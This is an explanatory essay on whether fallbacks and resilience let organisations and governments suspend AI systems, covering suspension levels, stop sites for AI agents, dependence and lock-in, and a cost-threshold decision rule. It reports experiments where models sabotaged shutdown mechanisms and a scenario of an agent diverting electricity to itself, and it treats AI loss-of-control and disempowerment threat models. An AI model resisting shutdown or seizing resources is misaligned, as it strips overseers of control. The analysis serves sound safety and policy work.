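# Whether resilience and fallback capacity make it feasible to suspend AI systems when a safety problem is found

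## What it takes to suspend an AI system

Suppose a bank monitors its payments with a machine-learning model and learns from the supplier that the model is unsafe. If the bank kept the older rules engine that the model replaced, it can switch the model off that afternoon and keep processing payments. If it scrapped the engine, it has to either keep using a model it no longer trusts or stop processing payments.

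Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, uses a version of this case to distinguish a model's quality from the firm's ability to carry on without it, two properties that are easy to confuse. The firm may have no fallback even if the model is accurate, fair and well documented.

Suspension means taking an AI system out of use temporarily, intending to restore it once it meets stated conditions. Suspension is more disruptive the more a service depends on the system, that is, the more the service fails or worsens without it. Shelby grades this dependence by substitutability, meaning how quickly and completely something else can replace the system. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could fall back to a reduced or non-AI path, such as clerks or a rules engine, without breaching its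 impact tolerance. Impact tolerance is the longest or largest disruption that the operator or its regulator has decided the service can bear. If no such path exists, the dependency is irreducible. Two banks can run the same model, yet the dependency is degradable for the one that kept its rules engine and irreducible for the one that scrapped it.

A fallback is another way of delivering the service while the AI system is unavailable, whether through people, an older version or a different system. Redundancy is spare capacity that keeps the service running if one component is lost. A service can have redundancy but no fallback when the AI system has a safety problem. For example, a hospital that runs one diagnostic model in two data centres has redundancy against a power cut, but if the model is faulty, both copies have the fault and the hospital has no fallback.

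Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going through a disruption and to recover from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt so that the next one does less harm. In one of its examples, for cyberattacks, automated shutdown isolates the infected systems while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations running.

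A continuity plan is an organisation's written and rehearsed arrangement for keeping essential services running during a disruption. Shelby argues that a fallback with documents but no resources behind it "is not a control". Staff must be available, know how to work without the AI, and practise often enough to keep that ability. If a firm has let its manual process lapse, the fallback listed in its register no longer exists.

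### Five levels of suspension

Suspension covers anything from declining a software update to cutting the electricity. It helps to distinguish five levels, in rising order of cost.

The easiest way to suspend an AI system is to refuse or reverse an upgrade. For example, OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The public had never had the model, so no public service had to replace it. Reversing an upgrade, known as rollback, is somewhat harder because the earlier version must still be available and work with the systems around it.

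The next case is withdrawing one model that people already use. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, opens with Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US government directive.

The third level, leaving one supplier, removes every model that supplier provides. Shelby describes a firm that relies on a single provider for its customer-service assistant, several internal productivity tools and the document analysis for taking on new clients. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but the firm would lose them all at once.

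The fourth level, stopping a class of systems across suppliers, will usually need a government. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes national circuit-breakers, prearranged powers that would let regulators order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across sectors. Courts can block such broad orders, as one did outside AI after the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010. The US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, but a district court blocked the order, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez recounts that the department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect.

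The fifth level is restricting computing, networks or power, and is for emergencies in which an AI system is outside human control. Gruetzemacher grades these containment measures into three classes. Class 0 is limited to a single data centre and barely reaches this level. Class 1 covers computing clusters, cloud regions and networks. Class 2 shuts down power and production. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 to disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people, and would reserve it for cases where the alternative is imminent human disempowerment.

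The available fallbacks depend on how much is suspended. A firm that refuses an upgrade can keep using the version it already runs. A firm that loses a model can turn to the same supplier's other models, and one that leaves a supplier can turn to a competitor. If a government suspends the whole class of systems, only people and other kinds of software can replace them, and restrictions on networks or power may disable that software too.

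An announced "pause" often delays new AI systems instead of suspending ones already in use. Late in 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly. But customers do not yet have the systems that such a pause holds back, so it is weak evidence on whether a hospital could do without one it uses every day.

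### Five conditions for a temporary suspension

Suspending an AI system temporarily requires five things: someone who recognises the problem, someone with the authority to act, a way to stop the system, people who rely on the service being able to cope with the interruption, and conditions for restarting it.

Problems are harder to recognize in AI than in most equipment because a model that has drifted keeps answering on time and in the right format, while a failed server stops responding. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model whose decisions get worse as the lender moves into a new market and the applicants change, even though every availability gauge stays green. Even an obvious change in a model's output can be ambiguous. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The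 share of patients who set off a sepsis-prediction model's alerts each day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell by about a third. Those counts alone don't show whether the model had stopped working properly or the patients had become sicker.

Rules on AI often leave unclear who has the authority to suspend a system. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means, and that the organisation using the system suspend use when it has reason to think there is a risk. Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of forty AI-governance instruments, and argues that even the AI Act does not settle who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

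Fallback capacity mainly affects whether people can bear the interruption. It may also affect whether decision-makers use their authority to suspend a system. Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they expect the harm from it to be manageable. This claim about their motives is plausible, but he offers no measurement of it. Even if he is right, fallback capacity is not enough on its own. A bank with fully rehearsed manual procedures will still run an unsafe model if nobody notices the fault, or if the person who notices has no power to switch the model off.

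Without terms for resuming, a suspension either drags on or ends when someone loses patience. In March 2019, for example, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect and allowed only aircraft already in the air to fly on and land. The order set no end date. The agency lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the work each aircraft needed before flying again. The full repair covered software, pilot training and recertification. Perez finds no AI instrument in force that specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders relax containment before they have dealt with the threat, the danger returns to roughly its earlier level.

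### Six places to stop an AI agent

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, databases and payment accounts, are the least straightforward AI systems to stop. A language model does not act by itself. When a user asks it to send an email, it outputs a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. The model and the program usually run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent, but none allows a complete stop.

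| Site | Who typically controls it | Why a stop there is partial |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as it generates output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer (the organisation using the agent) | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
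| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run afterwards |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. If the provider stops the model from generating output, payments that the program has already sent to the bank still go through. If the company cuts the agent's access to one payment tool, the program may try another. Shutting down the program's server ends the work only until someone starts the program on a different machine, and the model keeps serving its other users. Stopping the model's servers cuts off every customer of that model and leaves the company's program running with its last tool calls still open. No way of stopping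 the agent recovers money already paid or recalls messages already sent.

The company can reliably stop its own program by revoking its credentials or closing its accounts, because the program is conventional software and these steps work whatever the model produces. But the company doesn't control the model's servers, and the provider doesn't control the company's accounts. A full stop may therefore need several firms to act together, and Perez found no instrument that provides for a halt at several sites at once. Where the system is stopped also determines who bears the interruption. A company that stops its own program needs a fallback for its own invoices, while a provider that stops the model leaves all its customers needing fallbacks at the same moment, including those that never prepared any.

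### Immediate stops, sequenced stops and the safe state

Some systems can stop at once and others only in a set order. Perez draws the contrast from older technologies.

An escalator is the simple case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the red button, and stopping is generally safe. Even then, having a button does not guarantee that someone will press it in time. In February 2026, an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, caught a man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

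A chemical plant cannot be stopped safely just by cutting the power. It holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in mid-reaction, and a sudden loss of power or a badly timed valve can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore set the order of responses in advance. Operators respond to an alarm first. If a reading crosses a set threshold, an automatic system shuts the plant down. Relief valves and physical containment provide protection if those steps fail. US law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators, because a bystander who cut the power might make things worse.

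Stopping a train is difficult because it changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so their drivers have to be warned. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail, which went off under the next train to warn its driver. On current carriages, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, and the driver may continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

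AI systems fall all along this range. An assistant that drafts letters can stop mid-sentence with little disruption. An agent that moves money or allocates electricity may need to be shut down in a planned order, as a plant does, and with coordination among several parties, as a railway does. Unlike a train or refinery, it may also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Those tests were stylised, however, and the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios.

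A sequenced stop aims to put a system in a safe state, one in which operators can leave it without causing new harm. The disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows how a stop can fail to do this. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train of crude oil on a slope with too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, switched off the electrical breakers. With the engine off, the air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled down into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

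The AI Act requires that a high-risk system come to a halt "in a safe state" but does not define the term. Perez argues that whether an agent has halted safely depends on which sites people stopped and what they preserved at each. An agent that halts halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete, and scheduled tasks may still run the next morning with nobody watching.

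The public can still be in danger after the software reaches a safe state. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent works, but the plants recover over days, and the population has no fallback water supply in the meantime.

### Three positions

Views differ on how much fallback capacity makes it easier to suspend an AI system. Some argue that dependence on a system makes it impossible to stop, because people and institutions lose the ability to manage without it. Others, more hopeful, argue that fallback capacity keeps suspension possible if organisations pay for it and practise using it. A third group would replace shutdown powers with resilience, so that society prepares to absorb harm instead of relying on authorities to stop its source. They disagree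 about whether people can take the work back, whether another system or an older version would be free of the original fault, whether those in charge would suspend a system if they could, and whether any fallback would hold up in the largest emergencies. The underlying question is whether preparedness (plans, spare capacity and practice before a disruption) replaces precaution (restricting an activity before anyone has proved its harm) or makes precaution easier to carry out.

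## The case that dependence closes the option to stop

People who hold this position argue that shutting down an AI system causes more disruption as people come to rely on it, even if every system has an off switch. By the time a safety problem appears, the disruption may be greater than anyone in charge will accept.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, made this argument before modern AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". One reason is that the new technology and others come to depend on each other, so changing it means changing them as well.

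Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those activities also make it hard to remove. A hospital has to use a diagnostic model on its patients to learn how it performs on them, and after a year the hospital may well have rearranged its staffing around the model. Waiting for better evidence therefore makes it harder to act on that evidence.

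Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, not to refuse new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers on responsible innovation often take up this advice but neglect his other strategies. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision the "control cost". When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. He also favoured keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few large ones, although small units give up economies of scale. His case studies of inflexible technology included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. The warning signs he looked for were long lead times, large units,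 heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

Most of those signs are missing when a firm buys access to an AI model. The firm pays a subscription, starts within days and can often cancel within a month. The fixed costs come afterwards, when it reorganises its work around the model.

### How dependence grows

Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks who each settle 20 claims a day. It then buys a model that drafts the decisions, and the clerks check every draft. If the model fails in the first month, the clerks go back to the old method and lose little time.

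The insurer then redesigns the work around the model's speed. It takes on more customers, promises payment within an hour and removes the stages at which a clerk used to read the file. It now settles 10,000 claims a day. The firm still employs all 100 clerks, but they could settle only a fifth of those claims by hand, so the fallback is already too small before any jobs are cut.

Next, the insurer stops replacing clerks who leave and stops teaching new staff the manual procedure. With 20 clerks left, it can process 400 claims a day by hand, or 4% of the total. This loss can begin before the AI can do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skills for it. The shortage of skilled people then makes the AI more necessary. Collingridge found a similar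 feedback loop in energy planning. Planners built power stations to meet high forecasts of demand, consumers used more because of the extra supply, and the forecasts came true.

People outside the insurer adapt too. Repair garages rewrite their software to send estimates in the format the insurer's model accepts, and customers plan their budgets around same-day payment. Removing the model would then disrupt people who never chose it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a similar problem with physical infrastructure and supply chains, which become difficult and costly to change once established. It uses the term "lock-in" only when a past choice has made the alternatives effectively unavailable.

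A rival insurer that kept its clerks pays 80 more salaries, for people it needs only when the model is unavailable. If it raises prices to cover those salaries, it loses customers.

The last thing to go is the ability to judge the system. Clerks who have never settled a claim unaided may not notice when the model starts refusing valid ones. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) puts this loss into a formula for the benefit each user gets from delegating to AI:

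U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

In this formula, n is the number of users who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and rn is the gain from using what others already use. The model assumes that P falls as n rises, because errors go undetected and users lose the ability to evaluate outcomes. Even so, U rises as long as r is larger than the quality lost with each added user, divided by C. Delegation can therefore become more worthwhile to everyone while the results get worse. The formula doesn't establish how large r is for real insurers or whether quality falls in practice, but it shows that a whole industry can lock itself in without any firm acting foolishly.

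Regaining a skill may take longer than losing it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents another mathematical model, in which people recover a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have. In this model, a society that has completely delegated a skill to AI recovers almost none of it if the AI disappears. That result follows from how the model represents learning, so evidence on how real workers lose and regain skills matters more.

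### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human labour and support. Firms need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems take over this work, institutions will need people less, and people will lose much of their power to demand changes. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as managers and officials keep making choices that suit their own organisations.

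One result of dependence on AI is that institutions lose the ability to reverse decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely. They imagine laws so complex that citizens need AI to understand them, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts. A legislature in that situation could still vote to suspend the AI, but it might need the same AI to work out what the vote would do.

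Institutions also lose the incentive to suspend AI. The paper compares a future government funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its citizens. By the same reasoning, a government that suspended AI would cut off its own income. People also cannot count on one institution to correct another. If the state supports workers displaced by AI, those workers come to depend on the state, which depends on AI revenue. The state, which has the legal power to order a suspension, could then be among those with the most to lose from one.

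Gruetzemacher calls a similar process "slow capture": over several years, people lose meaningful control as critical sectors come to depend on AI, human competence declines and oversight weakens. He treats it as an accidental loss of control, and his general remedy for accidents is an automatic circuit-breaker that people can quickly reset. That remedy seems badly suited to slow capture. A stock exchange's circuit-breaker trips when prices fall by a set amount, but a gradual increase in reliance has no such obvious trigger. If the breaker did trip, people who could not manage without the service would have a strong reason to reset it at once, even if nobody had fixed the problem.

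In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet find stopping it harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. They list six factors that affect whether people can intervene. Four concern the stop itself, such as locating the dangerous process and having the authority to act. The other two are how far important functions depend on the system and whether an independent fallback exists. An organisation could do well on the first four and still keep a dangerous system running because it depends on the system and has no fallback.

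But this is a weaker claim than that nobody will ever dare to stop the system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe strong practical pressure to keep it running, and they say that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures can reduce that pressure. They also say that anyone who claims control has been permanently lost must explain why no realistic way back remains, and that a long period of dependence does not establish this. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, relies mainly on economic reasoning and historical parallels. These make the pressures credible but do not show that they would defeat every attempt at reversal.

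*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A suspension is an interruption, so the scenarios partly assume the answer to whether people could still stop. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that they have explained why nobody interrupts progress, but their explanation depends on how strong the competitive pressure is.

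### Acting before dependence forms

If AI systems become harder to stop with each year of use, they are easiest to stop before use begins. A government that blocks a model before release only makes the country go without an upgrade. If it waits until hospitals and banks rely on that model and its competitors, it has to shut down a whole class of systems already in use.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies a version of this argument to governments. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments that later judge AI development too dangerous will still be able to restrain it, and lists fifteen ways they could lose that ability. One is societal dependence on AI, together with public support for it. He rates this as difficult to reverse, one step below "almost impossible". He also expects dependence and the political influence of AI companies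 to make each other's effects worse.

Barnett recommends that governments act early and conservatively, because nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return is near. His plan would cap the computing power used to train new models but let people keep using today's models, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. This greatly reduces the problem of dependence, since society would give up only systems it has never used. Delay could remove that advantage. Barnett warns that if states no longer trusted one another's monitoring of AI chips, they might have to power the chips off as a last resort and lose the existing services too.

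However, dependence is only a secondary part of this case. Barnett rates five of his fifteen pathways as almost impossible to reverse, and all five concern the technology itself, such as more efficient training methods or the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy. He would still have grounds for acting early even if every hospital and bank had a perfect fallback.

A cap on training would not stop dependence from growing either. The insurer in the example could replace its clerks with a model that already exists. To prevent that, a government would have to limit how essential services deploy AI, or require them to keep a way of working without it.

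The other half of Collingridge's dilemma also counts against an early halt. Before a system is widely used, people know little about its harms, so a government that blocks it may give up large benefits to avoid a danger that does not exist. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible losses on each side. Barnett is concerned with catastrophes as severe as human extinction, and he argues that the policies needed to keep the option of restraint require relatively little sacrifice today. The case for waiting until the harms are known is much stronger for an insurer's claims model, where the worst outcome is a few weeks of wrong decisions and the compensation owed for them.

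### Wide use and deep dependence

The urgency of this argument depends partly on how much society already relies on AI, which the number of users measures poorly. A survey of whether firms use AI would count an office that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that cannot clear payments without a model, even though the office could go back to writing its own emails. A country could therefore cope with a suspension if nearly every firm used AI as the office does, but might not cope if even a few firms needed it to balance the electricity grid.

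The better test is what happens to a service when the AI goes: whether it stays within its impact tolerance, and for how long.

Broad evidence suggests that AI had not displaced people across the economy by early 2025, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular service could run without AI. Kulveit and colleagues wrote then that individual people still guided most economic activity, and that companies had delegated only a small share of decisions to automated systems, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendation. They also noted that payments for labour had stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century. Wage data would not show, for example, that a fully staffed claims department could no longer work without its model.

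The same paper proposes tracking, in future, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These measures would come closer than adoption rates to showing how far people have handed over control, but they wouldn't show whether a firm could take the decisions back. Finding that out requires switching the system off, or rehearsing a shutdown, and seeing which work stops.

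This evidence therefore does not show that whole economies are already too dependent on AI to stop using it. The claim is more plausible for single services, because one firm can dismantle its fallback within a few years without a visible change in national statistics.

### Whether dependence is a choice

The best objection to this position is that organisations choose how dependent to become. The insurer let its clerks go and stopped teaching the manual procedure, but it could have kept enough people to settle urgent claims and had them practise. *The enrichment paradox* gives a pessimistic account of recovery, but one of its simulations supports the objection. With a highly capable AI, a rule that people do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more human capability than having no rule. This gain is proportional, so the amount preserved could still be small if very little skill would have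 survived without the rule.

Those who think dependence closes the option reply that firms that make this choice are at a competitive disadvantage. To settle 20% of its claims by hand, or 2,000 a day, the insurer would need all 100 of its original clerks. A rival with 20 clerks pays a fifth as much in clerks' wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they cannot compete. They add that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more firms will try to evade it, and that countries that restrict AI may lose ground to those that do not. So they expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", though they still think it is possible to intervene now. Collingridge also saw competition as an obstacle to changing course because, as Genus and Stirling explain his view, rivals can become so absorbed in perfecting one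 technology that they stop exploring alternatives.

This reply works well against voluntary restraint, but less well against a rule that binds every competitor. If a regulator made all insurers keep the same manual capacity, none could undercut the others by dismissing its clerks, and customers would pay for the fallback through higher premiums. Competition between countries would remain, but it matters less for home insurers, which mostly sell within one country, than for exporters or armed forces, whose rivals answer to other governments.

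The reply also counts fallback staff only as a cost. When the model is unavailable, the insurer that kept its clerks can still pay urgent claims, and it may win customers from rivals that cannot. That extra business might cover the wages of 80 more clerks if such interruptions come several times a year, but it may never do so if they come once in ten years.

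## The case that fallback capacity keeps suspension feasible

If both firms learn that the claims model may be refusing valid claims, the insurer that kept its clerks also has an easier decision than its leaner rival. Only the rival has to weigh the suspected fault against the harm of suspending the model, which would leave thousands of customers without money.

People who think fallback capacity keeps suspension feasible accept that dependence makes stopping an AI system disruptive, but they think organisations and governments can reduce the disruption in advance. They also expect decision-makers to be more willing to stop a system whose safety is in doubt when they know that the people who rely on it can cope with the interruption.

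### Resilience to containment measures

Gruetzemacher makes this argument about containment measures, the most drastic level of suspension. He calls a society's capacity to live through such a stop "resilience to containment measures". If a power station is shut down, for example, this is the capacity of the people who used its electricity to cope without it. Security engineering is separate and keeps the stop physically possible, for example through a manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass.

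Much of the preparation would resemble ordinary national disaster planning. Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although he says no state has acted on their work. He also lists medical supply chains and energy, and says cold countries would be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter. He wants leaders to be confident in these arrangements beforehand, so that fear of the side effects does not stop them from suspending AI systems.

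Gruetzemacher limits this benefit to incidents in which an AI system is working against human control, where an official has to authorise each step. In accidents he would rely on automatic circuit-breakers, which trip without authorisation. But this limit seems too narrow, because somebody has to choose the trigger. A hospital with a tested manual procedure can let its monitoring software switch off a diagnostic model at the first sign of trouble, but without one it would probably demand much stronger signs, since each false alarm would leave patients without a diagnosis. Consistent with this, Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for the largest shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much damage.

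He also expects resilience to deter an AI system that might try to take control, since a threat to cut the power is credible only if people could survive the outage. This argument is more speculative because it depends on how such a system would plan, but the case for fallbacks in a bank or hospital doesn't depend on it.

### When suspension is worth its cost

A simple decision rule makes the argument more precise. Let p be the probability that a suspected flaw is real, H the harm from keeping the system running if the flaw is real, and C the loss from suspending the system.

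Keeping the system on carries an expected harm of p × H. Suspending it costs C whether or not the flaw turns out to be real. Suspension is therefore the cheaper choice when C is less than p × H, or

p > C/H

In a hypothetical case, a flaw would cause £500 million of harm if it were real, and suspending the system costs £50 million without a fallback but £10 million with one. Without the fallback, suspension is worthwhile only if the flaw is more than 10% likely to be real, and having the fallback lowers that threshold to 2%.

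| Probability that the flaw is real | Expected harm if the system stays on | Cheaper choice without a fallback | Cheaper choice with a fallback | Saving from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | Keep running (5) | Keep running (5) | 0 |
| 5% | 25 | Keep running (25) | Suspend (10) | 15 |
| 20% | 100 | Suspend (50) | Suspend (10) | 40 |

The fallback changes the decision only when the probability lies between 2% and 10%. Above that range, the organisation should suspend with or without a fallback, and having one only reduces the losses. But many early warnings may well fall within the range, because investigators have not had time to confirm anything. This partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, because an organisation that can suspend a system with little loss does not have to wait for the strong evidence that arrives only after years of use.

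A low threshold also means many false alarms. If an organisation suspends a system each time the probability of disaster is exactly 2%, it will be wrong 49 times out of 50. It still breaks even, because 50 suspensions with a loss of 10 each add up to 500, the same loss as the one disaster they prevent.

Gruetzemacher similarly proposes that the damage justifying a containment measure should be of roughly the same order as the damage the measure would cause. This test compares H with C but leaves out p, so it treats the threat as certain. Including p helps explain why he wants very high confidence before anyone shuts down the power supply. A shutdown that would cause harm of 400 to prevent harm of 500 is worthwhile only if the threat is more than 80% likely to be real. Anyone who thinks human disempowerment would be far worse than a long blackout would use a larger H and accept a lower probability.

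### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that suspension prevents all of the harm, but it will often come too late for that. If an agent has already sent half of its faulty payments, stopping it prevents harm of only 250, and the thresholds double to 20% without a fallback and 4% with one. The fallback still lowers the threshold by a factor of five, but both organisations now need stronger evidence to justify suspension.

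The rule also assumes that the fallback is safe. Clerks make mistakes too, particularly when rushed and out of practice. If their mistakes are expected to add harm of 15 during the suspension, the total expected harm from suspending rises to 25, and the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. If their mistakes added 40, the fallback would give no advantage.

A fallback helps less if it has the same flaw as the system it replaces, as an older version of a model might. Suppose 80% of the harm would continue on the older version. Switching to it would cost 10 and prevent harm of only 100, so the threshold would be 10%, the same as for stopping the service with no fallback. An organisation that did not know about the shared flaw would still think its threshold was 2%.

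The thresholds also rise with the length of the suspension. If suspension costs 50 a week without a fallback and 10 a week with one, a five-week suspension raises them to 50% and 10%. The weekly cost with a fallback can also rise as staff tire and the backlog grows.

Finally, the rule compares total losses, regardless of who bears them. A manager who would be blamed for an interruption, but not for harm from a hidden flaw, may keep the system on well past the threshold. An organisation that can suspend systems with little loss may also be more willing to adopt riskier ones, which would raise p or H.

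### A defined minimum service

A fallback can provide less than the service it replaces. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services during an AI-related interruption, but only at a defined minimum. A hospital would have to be able to triage patients, a bank to authorise payments and a water company to keep water flowing. Each sector would have its own rules on the minimum, because the consequences of an interruption differ.

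A fallback can be much cheaper if it only has to provide a minimum service. The insurer settles 10,000 claims a day with its model, and a clerk can settle 20 by hand, so replacing the model completely would take 500 clerks. If only 500 of each day's claims are urgent, 25 clerks are enough, five more than the leaner rival already employs. But the other 9,500 would have to wait, and after ten working days the backlog would reach 95,000. A minimum service also needs a time limit, because a claim that was not urgent on the first day may be urgent by the tenth.

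Perez proposes two further measures that would help an organisation suspend an AI agent. One is to keep offline copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them, and to test whether staff can restore the service from them. Without those copies, the clerks might not know which claims the agent had already paid. The other is to add a delay before certain actions become irreversible. For example, a bank could hold a large transfer before settlement or keep deleted files recoverable for a few days.

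The minimum service and the offline records lower C in the rule. The delay increases the harm that suspension can still prevent, because staff can cancel a transfer that has not yet gone through. Delays also slow legitimate business, so Perez would limit them to actions dangerous enough to justify the wait and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

He also proposes that the AI regulator keep its own continuity plan. Otherwise, a regulator that used an AI model to analyse incidents could lose its ability to manage the emergency by ordering that model to stop.

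Perez presents these measures mainly as protection for cases where a stop fails. Although he does not claim it, they would plausibly also make officials more willing to order a stop, because the same minimum service protects patients whether the AI system is down by accident or by order. He finds no existing law that requires organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI. The closest he finds is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring arrangements to move AI-dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

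### How to build a fallback

Shelby sets out a method for financial firms that other organisations could adapt. A firm starts by listing the services its customers most need, and then every AI component each service uses. The list is often incomplete. A supplier may have built AI into a product the firm bought, or a project team may have added a model to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the register. The staff who check models for accuracy and fairness also tend to keep separate records from the staff who keep services running.

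The firm then ranks each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it. Shelby's ranking has four tiers, which the firm uses to decide where to spend its effort.

| Tier | Type of dependency | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no fallback | Seek assurances from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | Critical, but the firm can replace it or work without it | Decide how far the service may worsen without the AI, and rehearse the switch |
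| 3 | Not critical, with no fallback | Monitor it and watch for its use spreading into critical services |
| 4 | Not critical and easy to replace | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

A component can change tier without anyone deciding that it should. One of Shelby's examples is a chatbot that answers customers' first questions. The chatbot belongs in tier 2 as long as the firm has a contact centre that could take all the calls. If managers cut the centre's staff because it now gets so few calls, the chatbot moves towards tier 1, even though neither the software nor the register has changed.

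Next, the firm sets impact tolerances. Shelby wants these to cover wrong answers as well as time offline. The insurer might decide that urgent claims can wait two days at most, and that the model has failed if it refuses more than one valid claim in a hundred. To apply the second limit, the insurer could regularly test the model on claims whose correct outcome it already knows. Shelby concedes that monitoring is much harder when a firm reaches a model through a supplier's interface, since the supplier may change the model without notice.

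After that, the firm has to staff the fallback and practise using it, since Shelby does not count a fallback as a control if it is documented but not resourced. He applies the same rule to human oversight, which firms routinely list as their protection against AI failure. If a rehearsal shows that the manual path has lapsed, he would class the dependency as irreducible and treat that as a serious finding.

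A documented fallback that doesn't work can do more damage than having none, because it leads the firm to underestimate C, the cost of suspension. Suppose the insurer estimates a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Its register lists the cost of suspension as 10, below the expected harm of 25 from leaving the model on, so it switches the model off. Then it finds that the clerks cannot do the work and that the real cost is 50, which is 25 more than the expected harm it was trying to avoid. It may also panic and restore the model before anyone has checked it. A rehearsal would have revealed the true cost while the model was still available.

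Finally, the firm adds up everything it gets from each supplier, since it could lose several models at once. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between the firm's applications and the models, so that engineers can change suppliers without rewriting every application.

This is a sensible way to find out what a firm would need, but it is not yet evidence that firms can afford to do it. Shelby's examples are simplified, his ranking relies on judgement instead of measurement, and he gives no figures for what the fallbacks would cost.

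### Spare capacity in French nuclear power

France has faced a version of this problem with its nuclear reactors. A single company, EDF, operates all 56, and their designs are similar. According to *Les centrales nucléaires d'EDF*, a chapter in a report by the French nuclear safety regulator, ASN, this gives EDF and the regulator a great deal of experience with the same equipment. It also means that one fault in design, manufacture or maintenance may affect every reactor. Engineers call this a generic defect.

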